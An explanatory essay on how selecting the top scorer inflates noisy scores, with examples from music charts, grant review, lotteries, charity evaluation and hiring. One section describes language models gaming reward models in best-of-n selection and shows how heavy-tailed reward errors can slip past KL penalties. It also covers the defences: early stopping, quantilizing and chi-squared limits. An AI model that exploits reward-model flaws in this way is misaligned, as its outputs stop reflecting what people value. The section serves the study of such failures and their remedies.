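In the earlier discussion of unequal noise, the chooser knew how noisy each score was and could shrink it by the right amount. If nobody knows which scores are noisy, an extremely high score may itself be a sign of noise. Denrell and Liu (2012) made this argument in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. In their model, as Liu and Tsay (2023) explain in *A normative theory of luck*, success depends on merit and on how strongly early success feeds on itself, and people differ less in merit than in the strength of this feedback. The most successful people then tend to be those with the strongest feedback, who needed only a little early luck.

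For example, suppose musicians' merit averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Half of them sell to a steady audience, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 5. The other half depend on word of mouth, and their errors have a standard deviation of 30. If we can't tell the two groups apart, a musician who scores 68 has an expected merit of 57.8, but one who scores 90 has an expected merit of 54.3. This is because nearly everyone who scores 90 belongs to the word-of-mouth group, where scores are a poor guide to merit. The score would have to rise to about 128 before expected merit returned to 57.8.

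Liu and Tsay describe the same pattern in real chart data. In an analysis of 8,297 acts in the US Billboard Hot 100 from 1980 to 2008, acts with a top-20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place, on average, with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th place did best with their next single. A record label might therefore do better to sign these acts than those with top-20 hits, though we can't tell from the data whether the top acts had less talent or whether a huge hit is harder to follow.

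In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) similarly concluded that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a surprise hit, can be a sign that a forecaster has poor judgment. A careful forecaster rarely predicts anything extreme, while someone who overreacts to weak evidence does so often and is occasionally right.

### Picking the best of many model answers

Language models have made it possible to measure these effects directly. In best-of-n selection, a model generates n answers to a question, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is kept. The reward model is typically trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Raising n is easy, so selection can become very strong.

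The best-known early study is a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI. They used one fixed reward model as a stand-in for the true value and trained other reward models on its preferences, so they could measure the "true" score of the winning answer. As n grew, that score first rose and then fell, a pattern that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes as common in best-of-n selection.

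Independent light-tailed errors can't explain the fall. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the rewards looked roughly normally distributed for most of the text they tried. They concluded that the errors in Gao's study probably depended on the true value, because features that wrongly raise an answer's reward may also make the answer worse. They couldn't rule out that Gao's reward models had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

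With an imperfect reward model, the true reward doesn't have to rise and then fall as n grows. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if every reward is too high by the same amount, the ranking is perfect and a larger n never hurts. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible patterns: the true reward can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

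They also state a theorem that, for any true reward, the curve changes direction at most once. This is too strong. Suppose answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of reward are right, the top 0.1 percent are right too, and all others are wrong. The best of three answers is then right 61 percent of the time, the best of 50 only 5 percent, and the best of 1,000 63 percent. The claim holds if the true value changes direction at most once as the reward rises. That may often be a reasonable assumption, but someone who sees results getting worse can't be certain that the decline will continue.

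In their main experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one. Each small model chose among up to 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell as n, the number of answers, grew. The quality of the training data probably matters a lot. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier result in which best-of-n selection started to do worse once n passed 16. In that case, 25 percent of the preference labels were wrong, which is about the rate at which human annotators disagree.

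#### A contest between right and wrong answers

The true value is easier to define when an answer is either right or wrong. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. When n is small, average scores matter most, so going from one answer to two improves the result if right answers usually score higher. As n grows, the tails of the two score distributions decide which answer wins. If both distributions are normal and wrong answers' scores vary more, a wrong answer will eventually win nearly every time, even if wrong answers score lower on average.

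Yano and colleagues used mathematics and programming problems for which earlier researchers had collected 10,000 model-generated answers each. The data covered 2,878 combinations of problem and model, and several current reward models scored the answers. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had a wider spread. Under these conditions, the success rate can rise and then fall as selection gets stronger. It declined in some settings, and levelled off or improved slowly in others.

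A perfect checker would have done far better, because if 5 percent of answers are right, 100 attempts include at least one right answer 99 percent of the time. The attempts usually included a right answer, but the reward model failed to pick it.

### Ways to limit selection

#### Stopping early

The most direct remedy is to find the strength of selection at which the true value peaks, and stop there. HedgeTune, a program by Khalaf and colleagues, does this using a sample of answers with both a reward and a true score, perhaps from a stronger but more expensive judge. Someone ranking thousands of candidates can apply the same idea by taking fresh measurements of a few from the top 1 percent and a few from the next 9 percent. If the top group is no better than the one below it, a stricter cutoff probably won't help.

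Yano and colleagues proposed a method that needs no true scores. It fits two normal curves to the rewards and assumes that the one with the higher average represents the right answers. If the wrong answers have the wider spread, their best reward catches up at roughly

n = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²)].

With spreads of 1 and 1.5, this gives n = 7 when the averages are one point apart and about 3,000 when they are two points apart, so small mistakes in the fitted curves can change the stopping point enormously. In tests with a reward model that was especially prone to this problem, the method gave better results than ordinary best-of-n selection, with far fewer answers, on problems where more answers eventually hurt. It didn't improve accuracy on problems where more answers kept helping.

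#### Choosing at random among high scorers

A chooser can also pick at random from, say, the top tenth of candidates, which AI safety researchers call quantilizing. This protects against rare, disastrous candidates that score very high. Suppose one design in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the test and gets the highest possible score. Taking the top scorer out of 10,000 designs will select such a design 63 percent of the time, while picking at random from the top 1 percent will select one about 1 percent of the time.

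Picking at random from the top tenth of 100 candidates protects against such disasters, but if there are none and the errors are normally distributed, it gives up about 30 percent of the gain from taking the top scorer. It also doesn't help much when the top group as a whole is poor, as in the industry where only 57 percent of the top tenth were skilled.

Soft best-of-n is a more gradual version that picks each answer with probability proportional to e^(λ × reward), so λ = 0 means a random pick and a very large λ means taking the top scorer. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the reward misleading only for the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers. With the best value of λ, the soft method achieved about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. But finding that λ requires some true scores, and anyone who has those could also use them to choose a better n.

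#### Staying close to a trusted baseline

Developers who train a model to earn high rewards usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new model gives, they divide the new model's probability of giving it by the original model's, and the divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio. They hope the reward model remains accurate for answers like those the original model would have written.

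Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail completely if errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the chance that the original model's answer has an error above x is 1/x³, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. A new model that copies the old one, but gives an answer with an error that large one time in 100, will raise the average reward by about 10 points or more at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If its errors instead exceed a million one time in 100,000, the reward still rises by at least about 10 points, and the divergence falls to 0.0003. The model hasn't improved in either case, yet the penalty stays small. With normally distributed errors, the penalty would prevent this, because making errors of 1,000 standard deviations occur one time in 100 would require a divergence of about 5,000.

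Kwa and colleagues also looked for such answers by searching for text that one reward model would score extremely highly. The best text they found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would have produced a divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points. They didn't search every possible text, but this is some evidence that the trick doesn't work on that reward model.

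Best-of-n selection already stays fairly close to the original model, with a KL divergence of at most 5.9 even for n = 1,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* suggests this is probably why one method based on staying close to the original model improved so little on ordinary best-of-n selection. It also reports that combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, as we would expect if the models share some errors.

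Limiting a stricter measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, does protect against heavy tails. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proved in 2025 that doing so also limits the gap between the reward and the true value. The two tricks above have tiny KL divergences, but their chi-squared divergences are about 100,000 and 100 million, so any sensible limit would rule them out.

The same mathematics limits the average error in ordinary selection. If errors average zero with a standard deviation of e, and the chooser keeps a share q of all candidates, the average error of those selected is at most e × √(1/q − 1). This is 3e for the top tenth and about 10e for the top hundredth. The limit holds for any shape of tail with a finite standard deviation, even if the errors depend on the true value, so the chooser doesn't need to know which kind of error they face. It can be well above the actual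 average, which for pure normal noise is only 1.75e in the top tenth.

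## Choosing which grants to fund

Research funders routinely rank scored candidates, and some have published enough of their scores for outsiders to check the results. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the country's main public research funder, explains its standard procedure to panel members in its *Guidelines for reviewers and referees* (2025). Outside experts first review each proposal, and usually two panel members then assess it in light of those reviews. The panel may drop the weakest proposals at this point. It discusses the rest, and each member privately votes a score from 1 to 9. A statistical model ranks the proposals from these votes, and the SNSF's research council sets a funding line where the money runs out. Since 2022, the standard procedure has allowed the SNSF to draw lots between proposals too close to that line to separate.

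Most funders follow the same steps up to the ranking, then fund grants from the top down. The votes are the score, and the true value is the value of the research the money makes possible.

### How far reviewers agree

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends more on medical research than any other funder. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes an experiment in which about 40 experienced reviewers sat on four mock NIH panels and scored overlapping sets from the same 25 applications. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. Discussion raised agreement within panels to 0.67, but agreement between panels ended at −0.05. Each panel had settled on its own view, so an applicant's result depended on which panel got the application. The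 team's fuller analysis in 2018 found no agreement about the quality of the applications in either the ratings or the written critiques.

All of those applications were good enough to have won funding eventually, which makes it harder for reviewers to agree. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (2024) notes that earlier estimates of reliability ranged from 0.00 to 0.50, but that several came from a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18 percent. On the full range, reliability was 0.6 or more. Similarly, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, report reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.50 for panels that voted only on the middle group of fellowship proposals, and 0.82 to 0.85 for panels that voted on every project proposal. Panels can tell strong proposals from weak ones, but they have trouble distinguishing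 between proposals near the funding line, which are the ones they have to decide on.

A narrow range is only part of the explanation. Agreement was still low when 412 scientists each reviewed three proposals from a set of 48 NIH proposals, half funded and half rejected. A reliability of about 0.2 seems typical for a single reviewer. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2018) cites figures of 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences and 0.19 for the sciences, but also one study with a figure of 0.80.

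*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, started from 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and that of the average score, usually from three to five reviewers, from 0.50 to 0.65. Reviewers disagreed least at the funder with the lowest reliability. Its applications all received similar scores, so even small disagreements were large compared with the differences between applications.

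Hesselberg and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement came from particular reviewers reacting differently to particular applications. Adjusting for each reviewer's habitual harshness or generosity would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5 percent, though it's worth doing because it takes little effort. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15 percent more than the others, perhaps because experts notice more things to argue about. Longer and more thorough reviews reduced disagreement by 6 percent. These findings don't suggest that a funder can eliminate the noise by training reviewers.

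### One hundred applications and money for twenty

Suppose a funder has 100 applications, can afford 20, and has scores with a reliability of 0.4. If the scores follow a normal curve, the 20 highest will average about 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by the reliability, as before, gives an expected true value of 0.56 on the same scale, and the other 0.84 is error.

The round is still worth holding. Choosing 20 applications at random would give an expected true value of zero, and choosing them by perfect scores would give 0.89. The panel achieves 63 percent of this possible gain, a share equal to the square root of the reliability. About ten of the 20 grants go to applications truly among the best 20, compared with four in a random draw. The other ten or so of the best applications get nothing because of bad luck in the scoring.

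A funder can improve on this by paying for more reviews. If one review has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k independent reviews:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.2, three reviews give 0.6/1.4, or 0.43, and six give 1.2/2, or 0.60. The next table applies these figures to the same 100 applications. It shows true value in standard deviations of true value, not of the average scores, because the spread of the average scores changes with the number of reviewers.

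| Reviewers per application | Reliability | Average true value of the 20 funded | Funded applications that belong in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 11 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.08 | 12 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 1.21 | 14 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.40 | 20 |

Going from three reviewers to six improves the funded group by 18 percent, and going from six to 12 improves it by another 12 percent. Many researchers treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability. To reach it, the Norwegian funders would need eight to 14 reviewers per application, which Hesselberg and colleagues consider far beyond what most funders can manage.

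Most of the extra reviews would be wasted on applications that are nearly certain to win or lose. Suppose the funder starts with three reviews of each application, then gets three more for only the 32 ranked from about sixth to 37th. Under the assumptions of the table, this achieves about 86 percent of the improvement from giving every application six reviews, with a third of the extra work. The funder should then shrink each average according to its own reliability before comparing them, because some are now based on twice as many reviews as others.

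The formula treats the average score from an unlimited number of similar reviewers as a proposal's true value. If nearly all reviewers undervalue unusual ideas, adding more reviewers will make the score very reliable but leave the bias unchanged. Funders therefore can't tell from reviewers' agreement whether the scores predict good research.

### Whether scores predict results

The two best-known studies used the same NIH grants and seem to contradict each other. Li and Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 standard research grants, known as R01s, that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 7 percent fewer publications, 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer follow-on patents. The differences remained after controlling for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, institution and career stage, so the reviewers weren't only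 rewarding famous names.

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants whose scores had put them in the top 20 percent, and found that the scores poorly predicted which grants would be more productive. They chose that range because the NIH now often funds only about one application in ten, so its hard choices are between applications that all scored well.

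Both results can be right. Scores could separate good applications from mediocre ones without separating excellent ones from good ones. A difference in averages can also be real but of little use for predicting how a single grant will turn out, because citations vary enormously between grants with the same score. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reviews an earlier study of 6,873 heart, lung and blood grants. In that study, given one grant that led to a top-decile paper and one that didn't, using the scores to pick the successful one would work 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip.

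#### The missing applications

All of these studies make scores look less predictive than they are. A funder sees scores for every application but results only for the ones it funded. Those applications have scores in a narrow range, and scores that vary so little can't predict much.

In the example with 100 applications, the correlation between score and true value is 0.63 across all applications but only 0.36 among the 20 funded ones. If a noisier outcome, such as citations, has a correlation of 0.40 with the score across all applications, that correlation falls to 0.20 among the funded ones. A researcher who has data on only the 20 funded projects will often find no significant relation and may conclude that the panel was guessing.

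Two other problems distort the evidence. Applications that win despite a low score aren't typical of low scorers, since somebody had a reason to make an exception for them. Funders also often renegotiate a project after the review, so the panel scored a different plan from the one that produced the results. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (2018) found no link between disagreement and citations, but it lacked outcomes for rejected applications and could follow only the 227 successful ones out of 2,063. An application that one reviewer loved and the rest disliked had probably been rejected, so the study couldn't include it.

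A better test needs results for the rejected candidates too. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference, publishes the reviews of papers it rejects, and most of those papers later appear elsewhere. Wang took 10,625 papers rejected from 2017 to 2024 and asked which ones the conference should have accepted if it had had a few more places. The papers with the highest average scores received more citations over the next two years than papers chosen at random. The scores were therefore still useful below the acceptance line, where they should be least informative.

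Judging grants is a somewhat different problem, because these reviewers read finished papers, not plans. Wang could also verify later citations for only about 70 percent of the eligible rejections, and citations are only a proxy for quality, since a fashionable paper may collect more of them than a better one. Still, the result suggests that studies of funded projects alone underestimate how well reviewers judge.

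#### Golden tickets

Wang was testing the golden ticket, an idea that several funders find attractive. It lets one panel member fund a proposal that the others would reject. The theory is that averaging scores favours safe proposals over ones that a reviewer strongly supports. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given reviewers such a vote since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials in its budget request for 2027. In one set of Swiss data, 22 percent of the unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line, so there would be many proposals to use a golden ticket on.

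Goodhart's curse makes this rule risky, because it picks an application for its highest single score, and a single review is much noisier than an average. The enthusiastic reviewer may know something that the others missed, but a large upward error could also produce one high score among several low ones.

In the conference data, a lone high score seems to have reflected reviewer error more than merit that the other reviewers missed. Wang ranked the rejected papers by how far the highest score exceeded the second highest, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. With extra places equal to 10 percent of the year's accepted papers, this did about as well as a lottery, to within five percentile points of citations. Choosing by the average score did 7.75 points better, with a 95 percent interval from 4.35 to 11.09. A real golden ticket might do better than this formula,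 because a reviewer who has only one will think hard about where to use it, which a score can't capture. Still, a funder with a little extra money should probably give it to the runners-up unless a trial shows otherwise.

### Near the funding line

Wherever the funding cutoff falls, the applications just above it will be nearly indistinguishable from those just below. An Australian study that Wang cites simulated different selections of reviewers by computer and found that 59 percent of the 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out on funding. Only 9 percent of all 2,705 applications were funded every time.

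Longer panel discussion seems to achieve little. In Finland, two panels scored the same 65 proposals, and their scores after discussion agreed no better than simple averages of the scores their members had given beforehand. The panel can instead get more reviews for these applications, as in the calculation above, or treat their order as meaningless and draw lots.

#### The Swiss method

The SNSF combines shrinkage with a small lottery. Heyard and colleagues treat each vote as the sum of four parts: the overall average, the quality of the proposal, the strictness of the panel member, and noise. The model estimates these parts together and calculates how likely each proposal is to be better than each of the others. A proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the sum, over all its rivals, of the probability that the rival is better. For example, if a proposal has two rivals, with a 30 percent chance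 that the first is better and a 60 percent chance that the second is, its expected rank is 1.9.

The funder then draws a provisional line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. Each proposal also has a range within which its rank lies with 50 percent probability. The funder accepts proposals whose range lies entirely above the line, rejects those whose range lies entirely below it, and holds a lottery among the rest for the remaining money. In a trial on fellowships from February 2020, the medical panel had discussed 14 proposals and could fund seven. The method funded the top five, rejected the bottom five, and left four in a lottery for the other two places. Three of the other four panels had a clear enough gap at the line that they didn't need a lottery.

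Heyard and colleagues acknowledge that the 50 percent range was a political choice. A 95 percent range is more common in statistics, but it would put many more proposals into the draw.

The model's ranking differs little from a ranking by simple averages. In simulations with 50 proposals and ten panel members, the typical error in a proposal's rank was 2.1 places using simple averages and 1.9 using the model. We would expect this from the earlier discussion of shrinkage, since most members vote on most proposals and the averages are about equally noisy. CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), an outside review of the first two years, found that more than 99 percent of the proposals funded outright under the model would also have won under a ranking by averages. The main effect of the model was to send some proposals to the draw that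 would otherwise have narrowly won or lost.

Some panel members told the reviewers that a quarter or a third of proposals were now going to the lottery, and that 5 to 10 percent would be reasonable. On average, 6 percent of submitted proposals went to the lottery. But the share varied a lot, so the members may have been right about their own panels. In one fellowship panel, 57 percent of the average scores fell within half a point of the line, and 29 percent of the discussed proposals went to the lottery.

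#### What a lottery costs

Other funders hold much wider lotteries, in which every application that passes a quality threshold has the same chance of funding. The British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand have all used this method. We can compare the losses using the earlier example of 100 applications and a reliability of 0.4.

| How the funder picks 20 | Average score | Expected true value |
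|---|---|---|
| The 20 highest scores | 1.40 | 0.56 |
| The top 15, plus five drawn from the next ten | 1.38 | 0.55 |
| Twenty drawn from the top 60 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Twenty drawn from all 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The narrow lottery reduces the gain by less than 2 percent, which a funder could easily make up by sparing the panel a long argument. The wide lottery reduces the gain by more than half. Its winners' scores are less inflated, but only because the funder mostly ignores scores when choosing them.

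A lottery can't raise the expected value of the funded grants if the funder knows how noisy the scores are. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove this for any model that assigns a probability to every possible combination of scores and true qualities. A lottery's expected value is a weighted average of the expected values of the sets of grants it might pick, so it can't exceed the highest of them. At best, when the sets are tied, the lottery does as well as choosing one of them directly.

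The same paper makes a case for lotteries when no such model exists. Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects and has no idea which is better, not even a probability. If it picks by a fixed rule, it may pick the worse one every time. A coin toss guarantees at least an even chance of funding the better one. Goldberg and colleagues extend this to long lists by giving each proposal a range of possible quality, such as from its lowest review to its highest. Their method chooses the probabilities that give the best result in the worst case. It never funds a proposal while rejecting one whose whole range is higher, which a wide lottery can do. Whether a funder should plan for the worst case is debatable, since most funders support many projects and can plan for the average result instead.

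The other arguments for lotteries are practical. Lotteries save panels time and reduce the chance that prejudice will decide between proposals of equal merit. One Swiss panel member said that without a lottery "you are really going to invent arguments to reject". In New Zealand, applicants favoured the idea by roughly two to one. However, a minority of Swiss panel members saw the draw as an abdication of responsibility, and a lottery doesn't correct biases that affect who gets into it.

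Lotteries can also move the arbitrary cutoff to the edge of the draw instead of removing it. For example, eight proposals might compete for two awards, with one winning outright and two in a draw for the other. If one reviewer adds a point to the next proposal down, it may enter the draw. Its chance of an award would then rise from zero to a third, while the chances of the other two would fall from a half to a third. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) found, using data from two conferences and the SNSF, that changing one review by one point could change a candidate's chance of selection by more than 0.3. An ordinary cutoff is even less stable, since one point can change a proposal's chance from zero to one.

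One option is a lottery in which the chance of winning rises linearly with the score, from zero for weak proposals to 100 percent for strong ones. In an example with four candidates and two places, the candidates with middle scores of 0.4 and 0.7 have 20 and 80 percent chances of winning. This uses more of the information in the scores than giving everyone in the same range an equal chance, and it limits the harm any single reviewer can do.

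### What the lottery trials found

In 2022 the British Academy began a trial in which it awards its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000 for projects in the humanities and social sciences, by lottery among the applications that pass a quality threshold. About 60 percent pass. According to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*, the number of applications has risen by about 70 percent, to more than 1,100 in a recent round. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or British Asian heritage rose from 13 to 19 percent, and their share of awards rose from 11 to 17 percent. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it was too early to judge the funded research.

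Most of the change in awards seems to have come from a change in who applied. If Asian applicants had kept the same relative success rate, their larger share of applications would have raised their share of awards to about 16 percent. The lottery may well have encouraged them to apply, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. However, if applications rise by 70 percent and the number of awards stays the same, each applicant's chance falls by about 40 percent, and more people spend time on applications that fail. Rejected applicants seem to take rejection better under the lottery, the Academy's chief executive told Times Higher Education for *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

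In Austria, the 1000 Ideas programme has used a lottery since 2019 to award small grants to risky projects. Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, reports on an evaluation by the consultancy Technopolis that compared these grants with the same funder's conventional ones. Winning a 1000 Ideas grant depended less on an applicant's past citations and more on signs of novelty and work across disciplines. The resulting papers varied more in how often they were cited, and about a quarter of the winners said their projects had missed their original goals. The funder wanted this kind of portfolio. But the programme also hid applicants' names and told everyone that failure was acceptable, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the lottery.

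Another benefit of lotteries is that they turn a funding round into an experiment. Applicants who win the draw are the same on average as those who lose it, so any later difference between them must come from the money or from chance. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used New Zealand's lottery this way in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. The sample was small, and such a trial measures how a grant affects a researcher, not whether a lottery picks better projects than a ranking does.

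A funder would have to assign some comparable rounds to a ranking and others to a lottery, then compare the resulting research, to test lotteries directly. Until then, the best evidence is indirect, and it favours limiting the lottery to proposals near the funding cutoff. Rejected conference papers with higher average scores did better than randomly chosen ones, which is evidence against ignoring scores. Near the cutoff, however, scores seem to matter little. A US stimulus programme let an NIH institute fund 165 grants that had missed its usual cutoff. Their citations per million dollars weren't detectably different from those of 458 grants that had met it, though the comparison couldn't rule out a modest gap.

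### Charities without a panel

The charity evaluator GiveWell faces a harder version of the problem because it recommends programmes by estimating how much good they do per dollar, without panels of interchangeable reviewers whose disagreement would reveal the noise. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued in a 2011 blog post that donors shouldn't take such estimates literally, even if they are unbiased. A rough calculation that shows an enormous benefit is more likely to be badly wrong than right, so the donor should combine it with a prior.

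If the error grows with the estimate, then past a certain point a higher estimate can be a reason to expect less. Suppose, as before, that charities save an average of zero lives per million dollars, with a spread of 100, and that each estimate has an error spread as large as the estimate itself. The corrected estimate is 50 lives for a charity with an estimate of 100, but only about ten for a charity with an estimate of 1,000.

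GiveWell does something like this for individual programmes. Its best-known discount applies to deworming, which treats children for parasitic worms. Most of the estimated benefit is higher income later in life. The evidence for that benefit comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment, and some critics find the effects implausibly large. As titotal describes, GiveWell multiplies the estimate by a "replicability adjustment" of 0.13. If we read 0.13 as a shrinkage weight and assume a prior average of zero, GiveWell is in effect assuming that the error spread is about 2.6 times the spread of plausible true effects.

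As of February 2026, however, titotal reported that GiveWell still made no explicit correction for having selected the top programmes from a larger field. GiveWell's reasons are that a prior is hard to choose and that its scrutiny of each programme already reduces the problem. The second reason is partly right, since a full correction after careful checking would be too strong. For the same reason, titotal thinks adding a general correction on top of the 0.13 for deworming would be a mistake.

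But some estimates remain less accurate than others even after scrutiny. GiveWell's calculations for two programmes contain very different amounts of uncertainty, according to a prize-winning essay that titotal cites. A programme with an estimate of 300 lives and an error spread of 200 looks better than one with an estimate of 250 and an error spread of 50, but shrinking both estimates using the same prior as before would reverse their order. titotal's main criticism is that GiveWell appears to judge each programme in isolation and so would treat the two estimates as equally trustworthy, though titotal isn't certain of this.

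Funders can judge programmes one at a time if they shrink each estimate correctly, because the estimates then need no further deduction for selection. But if they discount the estimate for a famously controversial programme like deworming and leave other weakly supported estimates alone, the programmes with undiscounted estimates will tend to rise to the top.

GiveWell partly avoids this with its Top Charities Fund, which supports only programmes backed by a large body of randomised trials. titotal approves of this rule, which resembles the earlier method of dropping the noisiest candidates. But the rule also excludes any programme that hasn't yet been tested in many trials, even if it is far better than the others.

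## Choosing whom to hire

Employers usually score applicants by interview or test and hire from the top of the list. Interviewers award points, but performance shows up later as sales, working code or a supervisor's opinion, so we can't simply subtract one from the other. Psychologists therefore measure both in standard deviations from the average applicant and link them by the score's validity, which is its correlation with performance on the job. If the relation is a straight line,

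expected performance = validity × selection score.

Suppose an employer gives 50 applicants for one job a structured interview, in which everyone gets the same questions and the interviewers grade the answers by the same rules. A recent estimate puts the validity of such interviews at 0.42. The top score among 50 averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the new hire's expected performance is 0.42 × 2.25, or about 0.94 standard deviations above the mean. A score that high is better than about 99 percent of applicants' scores, but the expected performance is better than only 83 percent of applicants' performance. If the employer expects the hire to perform as far above average as the score, the hire will fall short by 1.31 standard deviations on average. The hire also has about a 15 percent chance of doing worse than the average applicant would have done.

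Improving the measure can help as much as advertising the job much more widely. Raising the validity from 0.42 to 0.57 would raise the forecast to about 1.28, as would attracting 500 applicants instead of 50.

When noise is the only source of error, validity is the square root of reliability, and this formula gives the same answers as the earlier calculations for grants. Validity is lower if the interviewers share a bias, such as favoring charming candidates.

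### What the validity figures assume

To measure an interview's validity, researchers typically compare interview scores with supervisors' ratings of the people hired. In the structured interviews behind the most widely cited estimate, the raw correlation averaged 0.28, which gives a forecast of only 0.63 for the best of 50 applicants. Researchers then made two corrections, each of which raised the correlation.

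The first correction is for noise in the ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree, and estimates of the correlation between their ratings centre on 0.52 or 0.60. If the disagreement is pure error, the raw correlation understates how well the interview predicts real performance. Dividing it by the square root of the ratings' reliability corrects for this, and raised the figure for structured interviews to 0.37 and the forecast to 0.83. Assuming a reliability of 0.52 instead of 0.60 makes the corrected validity about 7 percent higher. The correction does not apply if an employer only wants to predict a supervisor's rating.

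The second correction is for range restriction. As in the studies of funded grants, those selected have a narrower range of scores than all applicants. Correcting for this raised the validity from 0.37 to 0.51 and the forecast to 1.15. The correction requires knowing how much narrower the range is, which most studies don't report. For these interviews, the estimate came from 14 of 245 studies.

The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter used the resulting 0.51 in a 1998 summary of hiring methods that has over 6,500 citations. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that much of the second correction, for range restriction, was a mistake. About 80 percent of validity studies test current employees, whom the company hired by some other method. If a company hires the top half of applicants on a test, the employees'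 scores on it vary only 60 percent as much as the applicants' scores. If it instead hires the top half on another measure that correlates 0.5 with the test, they vary 92 percent as much, so little correction is needed. Sackett and colleagues found no two types of hiring method with a correlation much above 0.5. They kept the correction for noisy ratings but dropped the one for range restriction wherever they saw no sound basis for it.

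Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare the old and new estimates in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The last two columns below show these estimates applied to the best of 50 applicants.

| Hiring method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Forecast, 1998 | Forecast, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 1.15 | 0.94 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
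| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 1.21 | 0.74 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Not all of these changes depend on the disputed correction. The figure for work samples, in which applicants do part of the job under observation, dropped because it now comes from more recent studies. Nearly all of those studies tested current employees, and the first meta-analysis to combine them didn't correct for range restriction either.

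#### The dispute over range restriction

Hunter, Schmidt and Le had argued for larger corrections in 2006, because the usual formula assumes that companies hire on the test under study alone, which they rarely do. They estimated that earlier work had understated the validity of ability tests by about 25 percent. That would put the forecast for the best of 50 applicants at roughly 1.5, more than twice the 2022 figure.

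Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, objected to the ranking in particular. Some of the 2022 figures include a correction for range restriction and others don't, so one method may rank above another only because of how the figures were calculated. They want every method treated the same way. Leaving out the correction amounts to assuming that the range is the same among employees as among applicants. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, replied that most of these criticisms concern other choices they had made. They had already conceded that range restriction matters when a company hires a tenth or less of its applicants by a method very similar to the one under study, but they think few studies fit that description.

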